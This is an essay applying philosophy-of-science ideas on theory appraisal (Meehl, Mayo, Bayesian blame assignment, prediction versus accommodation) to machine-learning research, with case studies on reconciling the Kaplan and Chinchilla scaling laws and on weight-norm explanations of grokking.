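So it matters a great deal how a theory got its 0.7. In a 1990 paper, the psychologist Paul Meehl wrote that he thought it irrational to bother amending a theory or its auxiliary hypotheses unless the theory already had "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record, and showed no clear signs of degenerating. A theory builds such a record by predicting things that would be a very strange coincidence if it were false, an idea Meehl named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. *Appraising and Amending Theories*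 (2025), a web page named after Meehl's paper, quotes it at length.

One successful risky prediction can support a theory more than many successful safe ones. Suppose that a theory has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a result that has probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. Observing that result would raise the theory's probability to 0.67. If the result had probability 0.8 even if the theory were false, observing it would raise the theory's probability only to 0.11, and the theory would need 25 independent successes of this kind to reach 0.67.

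A theory's good record does not justify every repair. In the passage quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl defends only adjustments that are not ad hoc, and he gives the theory's past successes as the reason to attempt them. The defender should also count only successes that the amended theory still predicts. If the repair excludes recurrent networks, earlier successes with recurrent networks no longer count.

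Meehl's rule can conflict with the Bayesian verdict. Under Bayes's theorem, a judge can give an untested theory a probability of 0.7 because its mechanism sounds convincing, and the probability would still be 0.62 after the failed run. Meehl would ask which risky predictions had justified the 0.7. The Bayesian calculation gives a degree of belief, whereas Meehl's rule concerns whether a defence is worth attempting. But his question is still worth asking about theories of training, because few of them have much of a record of advance predictions.

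### The cost of searching for a condition

The condition in the worked example came from the theory's own mechanism. A defender can also find one by going through old records until some setting distinguishes the runs that went well from those that didn't. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no settings on record, such as whether a run used warm-up, that they varied at random, and that none of them affects the outcome. Five runs produced some successes and some failures. A setting separates them perfectly if it was on in all the successes and off in all the failures, or the other way round. Five runs allow 32 equally likely patterns for each setting, and two of these separate the outcomes, so the chance for any one setting is 1 in 16. For at least one of the 20, the chance is

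1 − (1 − 2/2⁵)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

A defender with five runs will thus find a perfect but meaningless condition about 72 per cent of the time. With ten runs, the chance for each setting is 2 in 1,024, and the chance of finding at least one such condition falls to about 4 per cent. But if defenders may also propose that two settings have to match or differ, they have another 190 pairs to try, and the chance with ten runs rises to about 34 per cent.

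Even when a real condition exists, a search may pick the wrong one. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 settings decides the outcome, that all are equally plausible, and that the defender chooses at random among those that separate the runs perfectly. The defender then picks the right setting about 58 per cent of the time after five runs and about 98 per cent after ten. Real records are often less informative, because laboratories tend to change several settings together.

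### Mayo on severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that a search like this weakens the evidence itself. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), Mayo argues that a hypothesis passes a severe test only if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. That probability must account for how the hypothesis was found, including any search. If the defender had named one setting before looking at the five runs, a meaningless setting would have fitted by luck about 6 per cent of the time. After a search through 20 settings, at least one meaningless setting fits 72 per cent of the time, so the same perfect match is very weak evidence.

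A Bayesian can reach a similar conclusion. If a setting decides the outcome, it will match all five runs whether or not anyone searched, so the search does not change that likelihood. The Bayesian instead allows for the search by dividing the starting probability among all 20 settings, but a defender can say afterwards that the successful setting was always the most plausible one. The calculation of severity doesn't use that opinion, but it does require knowing how many settings the defender tried. Mayo rejects the complaint that this makes evidence depend on the experimenter's private intentions, and treats the search as an objective feature of the test, like sample size. That seems right in principle, though a judge without a record of the search may have to guess the number.

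Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, also objects to how Bayesians assign blame. She calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem, because one can choose probabilities to justify the verdict astronomers reached. Swapping all the theory's values with the assumption's produces the opposite verdict. In Mayo's view, the failed prediction only left astronomers unable to rule out tidal friction as the cause, without giving them positive grounds for believing it was responsible. The assumption's fall to 0.003 does not show this difference.

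The same criticism applies to the recurrent network. A new P(C) of 0.28 means a probability of 0.72 that something else was shrinking the weights, although nobody has yet examined the weights. Mayo would say that the failure does not count against T until somebody has ruled out such an effect, but also that the defender may not claim there was one. It is better to investigate the suspected disturbance separately. When one set of results from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, Eddington analysed the data to show that a distorted mirror was to blame. His belief in Einstein's theory played no part in this argument, and only made his opponents examine the argument more closely.

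Mayo is right that a calculation cannot replace an inspection of the weights. The Bayesian figures are more useful for deciding what to inspect. In the example, inspecting the weights would move the probability of T from 0.62 to either 0.79 or 0.19, so the check is well worth doing. The figures are also of some use when a check is impossible and someone still has to decide how far to trust the theory.

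### When fitting known data is a fault

Zahar and Worrall gave a theory credit only for data that nobody had used to build it, a requirement known as use-novelty. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that fitting known data is a bad method only when the researcher doesn't guard against overfitting. A theory can overfit as a network can, by matching accidents in the results that researchers used to build it. The search through 20 settings is an extreme case. One safeguard is to choose the condition using only some of the runs, then check it on the rest. A setting that matched five runs by luck would match the next five only about one time in 32.

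The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example from Colin Howson that helps show when it matters whether a hypothesis came before the data. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and uses the share of black tickets drawn to estimate the share in the urn. The data strongly support the estimate even though it came from them, because only one number was unknown and the way of drawing was already understood. A defender choosing among 20 settings has far more freedom and much less background knowledge.

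Patrick Maher compared two people who say that the hundredth toss of a coin will be heads. One has just watched the first 99 tosses, while the other predicted all 100 in advance and has been right about the first 99. Most people would trust the second person more, because the earlier successes suggest a reliable method. Likewise, a defender who named the condition before seeing five runs, and then predicted all five correctly, has given evidence of a reliable method that a defender who fitted the condition to those runs has not. Keynes denied that the timing itself adds anything. He thought hypotheses proposed in advance seem stronger because people usually have some other reason for proposing them. That would explain why a condition taken from a theory's derivation deserves more trust than one found by a search, even if both are new.

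Hitchcock and Sober also doubted that Mayo's requirement can separate good uses of known data from bad ones. They argued that if it permits someone to measure a table with a ruler and believe the result, it seems to permit searching for impressive correlations too. Mayo replies that they overlooked how each procedure works. A sound ruler rarely gives a badly wrong length, but a search often produces a false condition. Both sides agree that using known data is sometimes harmless. Steele and Werndl agree in *Model-Selection Theory*, where they use a case from climate science to argue that a general ban is too crude.

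A Bayesian calculation can therefore miss Hitchcock and Sober's concern, which is how a defender arrived at the new condition. Two defenders may offer the same amended theory with the same fit to the old runs. A judge who considers only the theory and the data will give both the same probability, but one who also considers how each defender arrived at the condition may reasonably give them different probabilities. Bayesians can include this information only by treating the method as part of the evidence.

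### Choosing the numbers

All the figures in the worked example are judgements. Shimony, whom Mayo cites, advised giving new hypotheses fairly low probabilities to leave room for others that nobody has thought of. A starting probability of 0.7 leaves only 0.3 for every other explanation of late generalisation, including the undiscovered ones.

A defender can also choose probabilities that protect the theory. If they assign 0.95 to T and 0.3 to C, the failed prediction raises the probability of T to 0.96. But they then have to use the same figures for earlier runs. If C has a probability of only 0.3 in recurrent networks, the probability that such a network does not generalise late is about 0.43 if T is true and 0.5 if T is false. Any earlier recurrent run that behaved as the original theory predicted would therefore count slightly against T.

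When people disagree about the starting values, a judge can repeat the calculation over a range of them. This table shows the probability of T after the failure, using the likelihoods from the worked example.

| Starting P(T) | C held with probability 0.3 | C held with probability 0.6 | C held with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

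From the middle of the table, raising C to 0.95 reduces belief in the theory more than lowering T to 0.5 does. Disagreement about C therefore matters more, which is fortunate because people can examine the weights to help settle it, but have no similar way to settle what probability T deserved at the start. If everyone accepts the follow-up test's likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2, two independent results that agree would bring the two sides closer together. Two successes would raise every value in the table to at least 0.78, and two failures would lower every value to 0.14 or less.

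This reply works only if people roughly agree on the likelihoods, and a vague condition has no definite likelihood. If the theory holds only for networks that are "large enough", one defender might give success at 100 million weights a probability of 0.9 and another might give it 0.3. Dorling similarly says that a theory's starting probability isn't well defined until someone has specified the theory's intended scope. A defender who starts at 0.9 and a critic who starts at 0.5 may disagree partly because they are assessing different claims.

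According to Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, predicting in advance matters much more for informal theories than for theories precise enough that anyone could compute the same probabilities from them. With an informal theory, people can adjust the likelihood after seeing the result without noticing. If the defenders of "large enough" won't say how probable success is at 100 million weights, a judge has no basis for raising the theory's probability when a network of that size succeeds.

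## Scaling laws that disagreed and the conditions offered to reconcile them

Researchers publish numerical predictions from scaling laws before the large training runs take place, so when one fails there is little doubt about what it predicted. The best-known failure concerns how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this that influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later language models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a different rule and used it to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. But Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their rule to real training runs, so something about those runs must have made large models look like a better use of compute than they were.

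### The formula and the best model size

Most later work starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues made popular:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. L is the predicted loss of the trained model. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

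Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. For a given C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the N that gives the lowest loss leads to:

best N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α + β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

At this size, adding 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as adding 1 per cent more tokens. If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, so model size and data should grow at the same rate.

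Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, but the best model size still grew as a power of compute. Their exponent was 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues' was about 0.5. Suppose the best use of some compute budget is to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and the budget then rises 100-fold.

| Rule | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens | New model | New data | Tokens per parameter |
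|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (0.73) | 29-fold | 3.5-fold | 29 billion parameters | 69 billion tokens | 2.4 |
| Hoffmann (0.5) | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10 billion parameters | 200 billion tokens | 20 |

### Testing the learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually, so that it is close to zero when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, even for comparisons at budgets so small that the rate had hardly begun to fall. On this view, Kaplan and colleagues relied on a faulty auxiliary hypothesis, that the loss partway through a long schedule matches the loss from a run planned to stop there.

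Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) pointed out this gap and tested whether it does, with over 900 training runs using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They began with Kaplan and colleagues' main settings and corrected one suspected fault after another.

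| Settings | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting last-layer compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The exponents in the top row are close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

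Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in a language model's last layer, which gives every possible token a score. This understated the total computation by roughly 10 per cent in the larger models and 90 per cent in the smallest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens of every run. Small models with small compute budgets should have finished training by then, so they needed extra tokens just to get past the warm-up, and this made the best model size look too small at low budgets. Porian and colleagues instead used as many warm-up tokens as the model had parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' batches also held over 500,000 tokens, which left small models with only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimiser setting separately for each model size.

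Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final settings reached an exponent of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate. The decay schedule therefore doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, and Hoffmann and colleagues' result can be reproduced without it. Decay did lower the loss, increasingly so at larger budgets, so they were right that it matters for performance. But a change that lowers the loss by about the same amount at every model size doesn't change which size is best.

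The table doesn't show exactly how much each setting contributed to the disagreement. The settings interact, so correcting them in a different order might have changed the effect of each. The last step also made two changes at once, tuning the optimiser and removing the decay.

### Counting the parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a similar counting problem mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. With N now standing for the remaining parameters, Pearce and Song estimated from the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' study that:

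total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Embeddings make up less than 5 per cent of the total when N is 1 billion, about half when N is 10 million, and about 83 per cent when N is 1 million. Leaving them out therefore causes the most distortion when N is small.

Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law to simulate 20 models in the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they excluded the embeddings, the exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which estimates of the constants they used. They then trained five models with under 5 million parameters each and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

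The condition in this explanation is derived, and anyone can check it before the outcome is known by calculating what share of a planned model's parameters are embeddings. The same algebra implies that the distortion disappears in large models.

Pearce and Song's small runs are also evidence against the schedule explanation. With the best learning rate for each model, the exponent was 0.49 without decay, 0.46 with one decay schedule per model, and 0.49 with a separate schedule for each of six run lengths, which is how Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. Switching from one schedule per model to separate schedules therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas it should have fallen if the schedule explanation were right.

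The two reconciliations don't fully agree. Pearce and Song came close to 0.73 with only the counting fault and small scale. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 with tuned settings, but only after restoring both the counting fault and the long warm-up. Different combinations of faults can evidently produce similar exponents, so a result near 0.73 is weak evidence for any particular combination. Comparisons in which a single change moved the exponent are better evidence.

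### Did the known answer guide the corrections?

The corrections made by Porian and colleagues have justifications that don't depend on the exponent. This matters because they knew which exponent they were trying to reach, and someone who tries enough settings can reach almost any figure. Including the last layer makes the arithmetic more accurate. The best size for a given budget is supposed to mean the best among well-trained models. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss at small budgets by up to 0.5, so both changes would have been improvements even if the exponent had moved the other way.

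They also had results they hadn't used to choose the settings. They tuned the optimiser only on RefinedWeb, and the same settings gave an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2. A model with 901 million parameters, trained with more compute than the runs used for the fit, reached a loss in line with the trend.

Porian and colleagues tuned each model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and this could have favoured models trained at that ratio. They replied that small models trained on more tokens already had enough steps under the old settings, so further tuning would have helped little. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the full experiment with separate tuning for every ratio.

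All the faults they found matter less as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is therefore a fair description of small models measured and trained in a particular way. That condition explains the old results but doesn't make the rule reliable for its main purpose, planning large models.

### Refitting Hoffmann's law

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit needed a correction too. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extracted the data from the published study and refitted the formula to correct what they considered minor errors in the procedure. According to Pearce and Song, the refit raises the exponent implied by the formula's constants from 0.46 to 0.51.

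Both figures are close to 0.5, but the constants differ in other ways as well. At Chinchilla's compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the formula for the best parameter count N gives about 41 billion with the published constants and 73 billion with the refitted ones. Chinchilla had 67 billion parameters by Porian and colleagues' count. Anyone who relied on the published constants would have built a much smaller model than Chinchilla, whose success made the law famous.

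The refitted constants also give a rough estimate of how much compute Kaplan and colleagues' rule wastes. In the 100-fold example, the 10-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 2.13 and the 29-billion-parameter model 2.15. A well-balanced run could reach 2.15 with about two-thirds of the compute. Although the waste is large, a difference of 0.02 in the loss is easy to overlook unless someone trains both models.

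### How far tuned small models can be trusted

Because these faults were worst in small models, one response was to stop trusting scaling laws fitted to small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the missing condition is thorough tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They could not fit a usable law after trying only 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations a law became visible, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

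The condition "the law holds for fully tuned models" could easily end up being defined by the outcome, because a defender could say that any model that departs from the law needs more tuning. Lourie and colleagues treat the absence of a scaling law as a sign that something is probably wrong with the settings, the model or the code. But they also have a check that doesn't involve the law. Near the best settings, the losses from a random search at one model size should follow a known type of distribution. A researcher can check for this distribution at each size before comparing sizes.

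They also tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law with each. This doesn't contradict Pearce and Song, who studied the best model size. Formulas can fit the losses well under either count and still imply different divisions of the budget.

Tuning does not make long extrapolation reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data but gave widely different values for the constant term, E. The other two terms shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, so a long-range forecast is largely an estimate of E. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the predicted winner at very large scale depended on whether the researchers fitted a separate E for each design. Their evidence supports extrapolating to models roughly eight times larger than those used for fitting, which is useful but much less than the gap between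 a 34-million-parameter model and a commercial one.

### Changing the formula

In the standard formula, size and data contribute separate terms, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects added up. Kaplan and colleagues' original formula had allowed for such an interaction, so Videau and colleagues combined the two approaches:

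L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 gives the standard formula, so the formula with k can always match the fitted runs at least as well. The useful evidence therefore comes from other runs. On Videau and colleagues' own set of runs, adding k reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent for three models beyond the fitted range in both size and data. On a larger public set called Farseer, the error for seven such models fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent, but it fell by more than half for models beyond the range in only size or only data.

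The combined formula does not settle the choice between 0.73 and 0.5. Raising the sum to a power changes the loss but not which N makes it lowest, so the exponent is still β/(α + β). But fitting the new formula gives different values for the constants. Videau and colleagues report that the gap between the two formulas' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter grows with compute, reaching 100-fold at the compute of the largest models. Much about the largest runs therefore remains unsettled, despite agreement on an exponent of about 0.5 at moderate scale.

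Another problem is that the standard formula was developed for training with plentiful data, in which the model sees each example once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) describes three ways it fails elsewhere. First, the predicted loss rises without limit as the data shrink towards nothing. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 1,000 tokens of data, for example, the data term alone is over 160, whereas guessing at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.4. Second, the formula cannot represent overfitting, because a larger N always lowers the predicted loss. Third, it predicts the same loss for ten passes through 1 billion tokens as for one pass through 10 billion.

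Their replacement separates D, the number of different training examples, from T, the number the model sees including repeats. With L₀ for the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

The term containing c represents overfitting and grows when the model is large relative to the amount of distinct data. Since h/(1 + h) lies between 0 and 1, the loss stays between E and L₀. When data is plentiful and training makes a single pass over it, the formula is close to the standard one.

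Bryant and Liu's formula predicts what happens when data is limited or reused, whereas restricting the old law to single-pass training with plentiful data would have been correct but would have excluded those cases. They compared their formula with existing ones on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Theirs had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions were higher compute for language models trained on simple stories, and more data for networks that classify handwritten digits. They state that each fit applies to one family of network designs, one distribution of data and one training recipe.

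### Excluding runs by their loss

Anyone can check a condition about data or model size before a run starts. A condition about the loss is riskier, because a scaling law is supposed to predict the loss.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, analysed 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, using data that Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted. They fitted the standard formula to the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of the 24 larger ones. They reported one fit to all 221 runs and another that left out every run with a loss above 3.15. They said they used this threshold to filter out short runs with high losses because the data don't include learning-rate schedules.

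| | Fitted to all 221 runs | Fitted to the 205 runs with loss up to 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.671 | 0.557 |
| Average error on the 23 larger runs that pass the filter | 1.92% | 1.34% |
| Average error on all 24 larger runs | 1.96% | 2.34% |

Filtering out 16 runs moved the exponent by about half the distance between Kaplan's figure and Hoffmann's. Whether this improved the predictions depends on whether the filter also applies to the test runs. The averages imply that the error on the one excluded large run was about 3 per cent without the filter and about 25 per cent with it.

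Zhao and Ren note that the filtered exponent is closer to 0.484, the value from a fit to models of all sizes. But they applied the same filter to that fit, so the comparison can't show that filtering was right. Better evidence for the filter comes from using the laws fitted with and without it to choose among existing runs with large budgets. The chosen runs' loss exceeded that of the best available run by an average of 0.039 with the filter and 0.091 without it.

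They connect the higher unfiltered exponent with poorly matched training settings, which can raise it according to their theory. Nobody can check this, because the data contain no record of the settings. The standard formula may also simply fit these runs badly, since Videau and colleagues found its largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance. If so, the filter removed evidence against the formula.

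If the concern was short runs, Zhao and Ren could have filtered more fairly by setting a minimum number of tokens, or of tokens per parameter, because the data include both N and D. A limit on the loss can separate two runs with the same size and data purely by chance. Their reason for filtering also doesn't explain why the limit should be 3.15. Anyone who has to filter by outcome should at least report the exponent for several thresholds and keep every run in the test set.

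### From loss to performance on tasks

People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Lourie and colleagues cite work showing that models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities when the training data stay the same. But scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, and Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Researchers have responded by claiming predictability only for certain measures and over certain distances of extrapolation.

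In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied performance on 12 benchmarks for models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter. They found that the negative logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, fell as a power of compute. Their predictions for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute were wrong by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

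They also excluded results by outcome, fitting the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This filter is easier to defend than Zhao and Ren's because it applied to the smaller models used for fitting, so a forecaster can tell whether the condition holds before training the large one. However, the law can't predict when a model will first do better than chance on a task, which is sometimes what people most want to know.

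The reliability of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia models trained with less compute to predict how often the one trained with the most would solve a mathematics problem at least once in k attempts. For one attempt or 100, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. A forecaster knows both the compute gap and the number of attempts in advance, so can apply these conditions before seeing the result. But Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the limits from a single target model in one family, and other researchers would need to test them on different models before treating them as general.

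## Grokking and the weight-norm explanation

Most theories of grokking began as explanations of curves that researchers had already seen, so predictions that could have failed are harder to find for grokking than for scaling laws. The best-known theory is that a network generalises late because its weights first have to shrink. Critics later found networks that grokked while their weights grew, and defenders responded by adding several conditions to the theory. One research group revised its account of the weight norm three times between March and June 2026.

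### The standard experiment

The usual task is modular addition, in which the network sees two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 97 there are 9,409 possible inputs. Researchers typically train the network on 40 or 50 per cent of these and keep the rest for testing. Power and colleagues first reported grokking on tasks like this in 2022.

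*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs in which a small transformer usually reached 99 per cent training accuracy by step 800 and 99 per cent test accuracy at around step 1,800. Other set-ups take tens of thousands of steps. In the ten runs, the squared weight norm was about 3,900 when training accuracy reached 99 per cent and later settled near 300. Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network and found that it had learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them using trigonometric identities.

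In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed that the weight norm controls the delay before generalisation. They compared networks trained at different fixed norms and found that networks with large weights could fit the training data, but only those with norms in a middle range performed well on test data. On this view, a network that starts with large weights memorises first and generalises once weight decay has reduced its norm to that range. Halving the strength of weight decay should therefore roughly double the delay. *Omnigrok* also produced grokking on handwritten digits, where it doesn't normally occur, by starting with unusually large weights.

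### What circuit efficiency predicted

*Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma and colleagues, 2023) gave a different reason why weight decay matters. Weight decay favours whichever solution gives confident correct answers with the smallest weights. Memorising needs larger weights for every extra training example, while a general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. Suppose that memorising needs 1 unit of weight per example and the rule needs 1,000 in total. The rule then needs less weight than memorising once there are more than 1,000 examples. Grokking happens above this critical number because the rule needs less weight but is slower to learn.

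They used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported. If someone trains a grokked network further on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising needs a smaller weight norm than generalising, so the network should lose its ability to generalise, which they called ungrokking. Close to the critical number, the two solutions need about the same weight norm, so some networks should generalise late and only partly, which they called semi-grokking. They then looked for both effects and found them.

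This is the kind of record that Meehl thought a theory must have to be worth defending. But the record supports a claim about how heavily weight decay penalizes one solution compared with the other. It doesn't show that the total norm has to fall to a particular value, or that grokking needs weight decay.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network to fit a simple polynomial, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test error fell long after the training error did, while the weight norm rose. In *When Data Falls Short* (November 2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi trained networks to imitate one that had already grokked, and these also grokked with no weight decay and a rising norm. The polynomial experiment is the stronger counterexample, because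 the imitating networks were trained on outputs that already contained information about the general rule.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases. Golechha found grokking without weight decay on handwritten digits and film reviews, and the norm again rose. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with regularisation that favours sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew as the network generalised.

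These results refute the general claim that grokking happens only after the weight norm falls. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark derived their waiting time for networks regularised only by weight decay, so a defender can fairly keep the claim for those networks, but can no longer say that a falling norm is the general cause of grokking.

Kumar and colleagues propose that the network begins with lazy training. It first fits the training data with its initial features, which generalise poorly, and learns better ones later. They lengthened or shortened the delay before it generalises by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which makes training more or less lazy. Large starting weights also make training lazier, so this explanation covers many of the *Omnigrok* results without treating the weight norm as the cause.

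Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute the failure to grok without weight decay to rounding errors. A classifier gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Once a network has memorised its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its logits larger. Eventually the probability of the right answer rounds to 1. If a wrong answer's logit is 17 lower than the right one's, it adds about 0.00000004 to a sum that starts at 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result back to 1. The gradient then vanishes and learning stops. Weight decay helps by keeping the logits small. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that avoids the rounding problem, networks grokked without weight decay.

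Both rival theories make the same prediction as the norm theory for the standard experiment, where weight decay shrinks the norm, changes the features and limits the logits at once. To distinguish the norm theory from its rivals, researchers have to control the norm directly.

### March 2026: the norm has to fall

The work on norm separation came from a group led by Truong Xuan Khanh in Hanoi. Let V be the squared weight norm, and suppose that after memorisation it shrinks by a fraction γ at each step. After t steps it is V_mem × e^(−γt), where V_mem is its value at memorisation. Setting this equal to V_post, the value after grokking, and solving for t gives the March delay law:

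delay ≈ (1/γ) × log(V_mem / V_post)

In the ten runs described above, the formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000.

Truong and colleagues also offered a proof that norm separation (V_mem larger than V_post) is necessary for any delay. The theorem assumes weight decay, and they said that grokking without it might need separate treatment. The runs without weight decay are therefore outside the scope that Truong and colleagues had already stated.

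The evidence for the theory included 293 training runs, but the norm fell in most of them, so they could not test whether a falling norm is necessary for delayed generalisation. The clearest test was 15 runs on sparse parity, a task in which three bits in a string of 20, 30 or 40 determine the answer and the network has to find out which three. The squared norm ended at 1.6 to 2.0 times its value at memorisation, and none of the runs showed a delay.

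That agrees with the theorem's conclusion, but the proof doesn't cover these runs. It assumes that the norm shrinks towards a low floor after memorisation, and the norm rose in all 15 runs. For this reason, the group excluded sparse parity from the theorem's scope in May and left a proof covering both cases to future work. The 15 runs therefore supported a pattern that the group had not derived from the theory.

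The modular addition runs may also include a counterexample. With a weight decay of 2, three of ten seeds grokked after more than 40,000 steps, although the average squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 at the end. Averages can hide a gap between the two norms in the three runs that grokked, so a judge would need the norms for those runs. Truong and colleagues say that strong weight decay removes the gap and stops the mechanism from operating. This explanation accounts for the seven failures but not the three successes.

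Their handling of another condition is easier to judge. The derivation treats the network's output as a straight-line function of its weights, which they justify for networks much wider than about 2,000. Theirs had a width of 128. They replied that the condition was sufficient but not necessary, and that an exponential curve fitted the falling norm with R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.999 in all 293 runs. But their own tables list values of about 0.992 for modular multiplication, and on sparse parity the norm did not even fall. Even a better fit would not have tested the assumption they waived, because weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially whenever the gradients are small, whether or not the output is a straight-line function of the weights.

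### May 2026: the direction has to change too

The next version, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, made a more useful prediction. It replaced V_post, which nobody knows until the run is over, with a threshold V* measured on one set of runs:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and κ corrects for the AdamW optimiser. With the fitted values κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501, a network that memorises at V_mem = 11,800 with ηλ = 0.001 should grok about 3,080 steps later.

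On 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, the theory predicted the delays with an average error of 17.7 per cent, even though the delays varied by a factor of 41. This is a fair independent test, and the theory did well. It did worse on smaller versions of the task, with an error of about 70 per cent at p = 53. The claim that the constants carry over to another architecture is weaker than it sounds, because four of the ten runs used to fit them came from that architecture.

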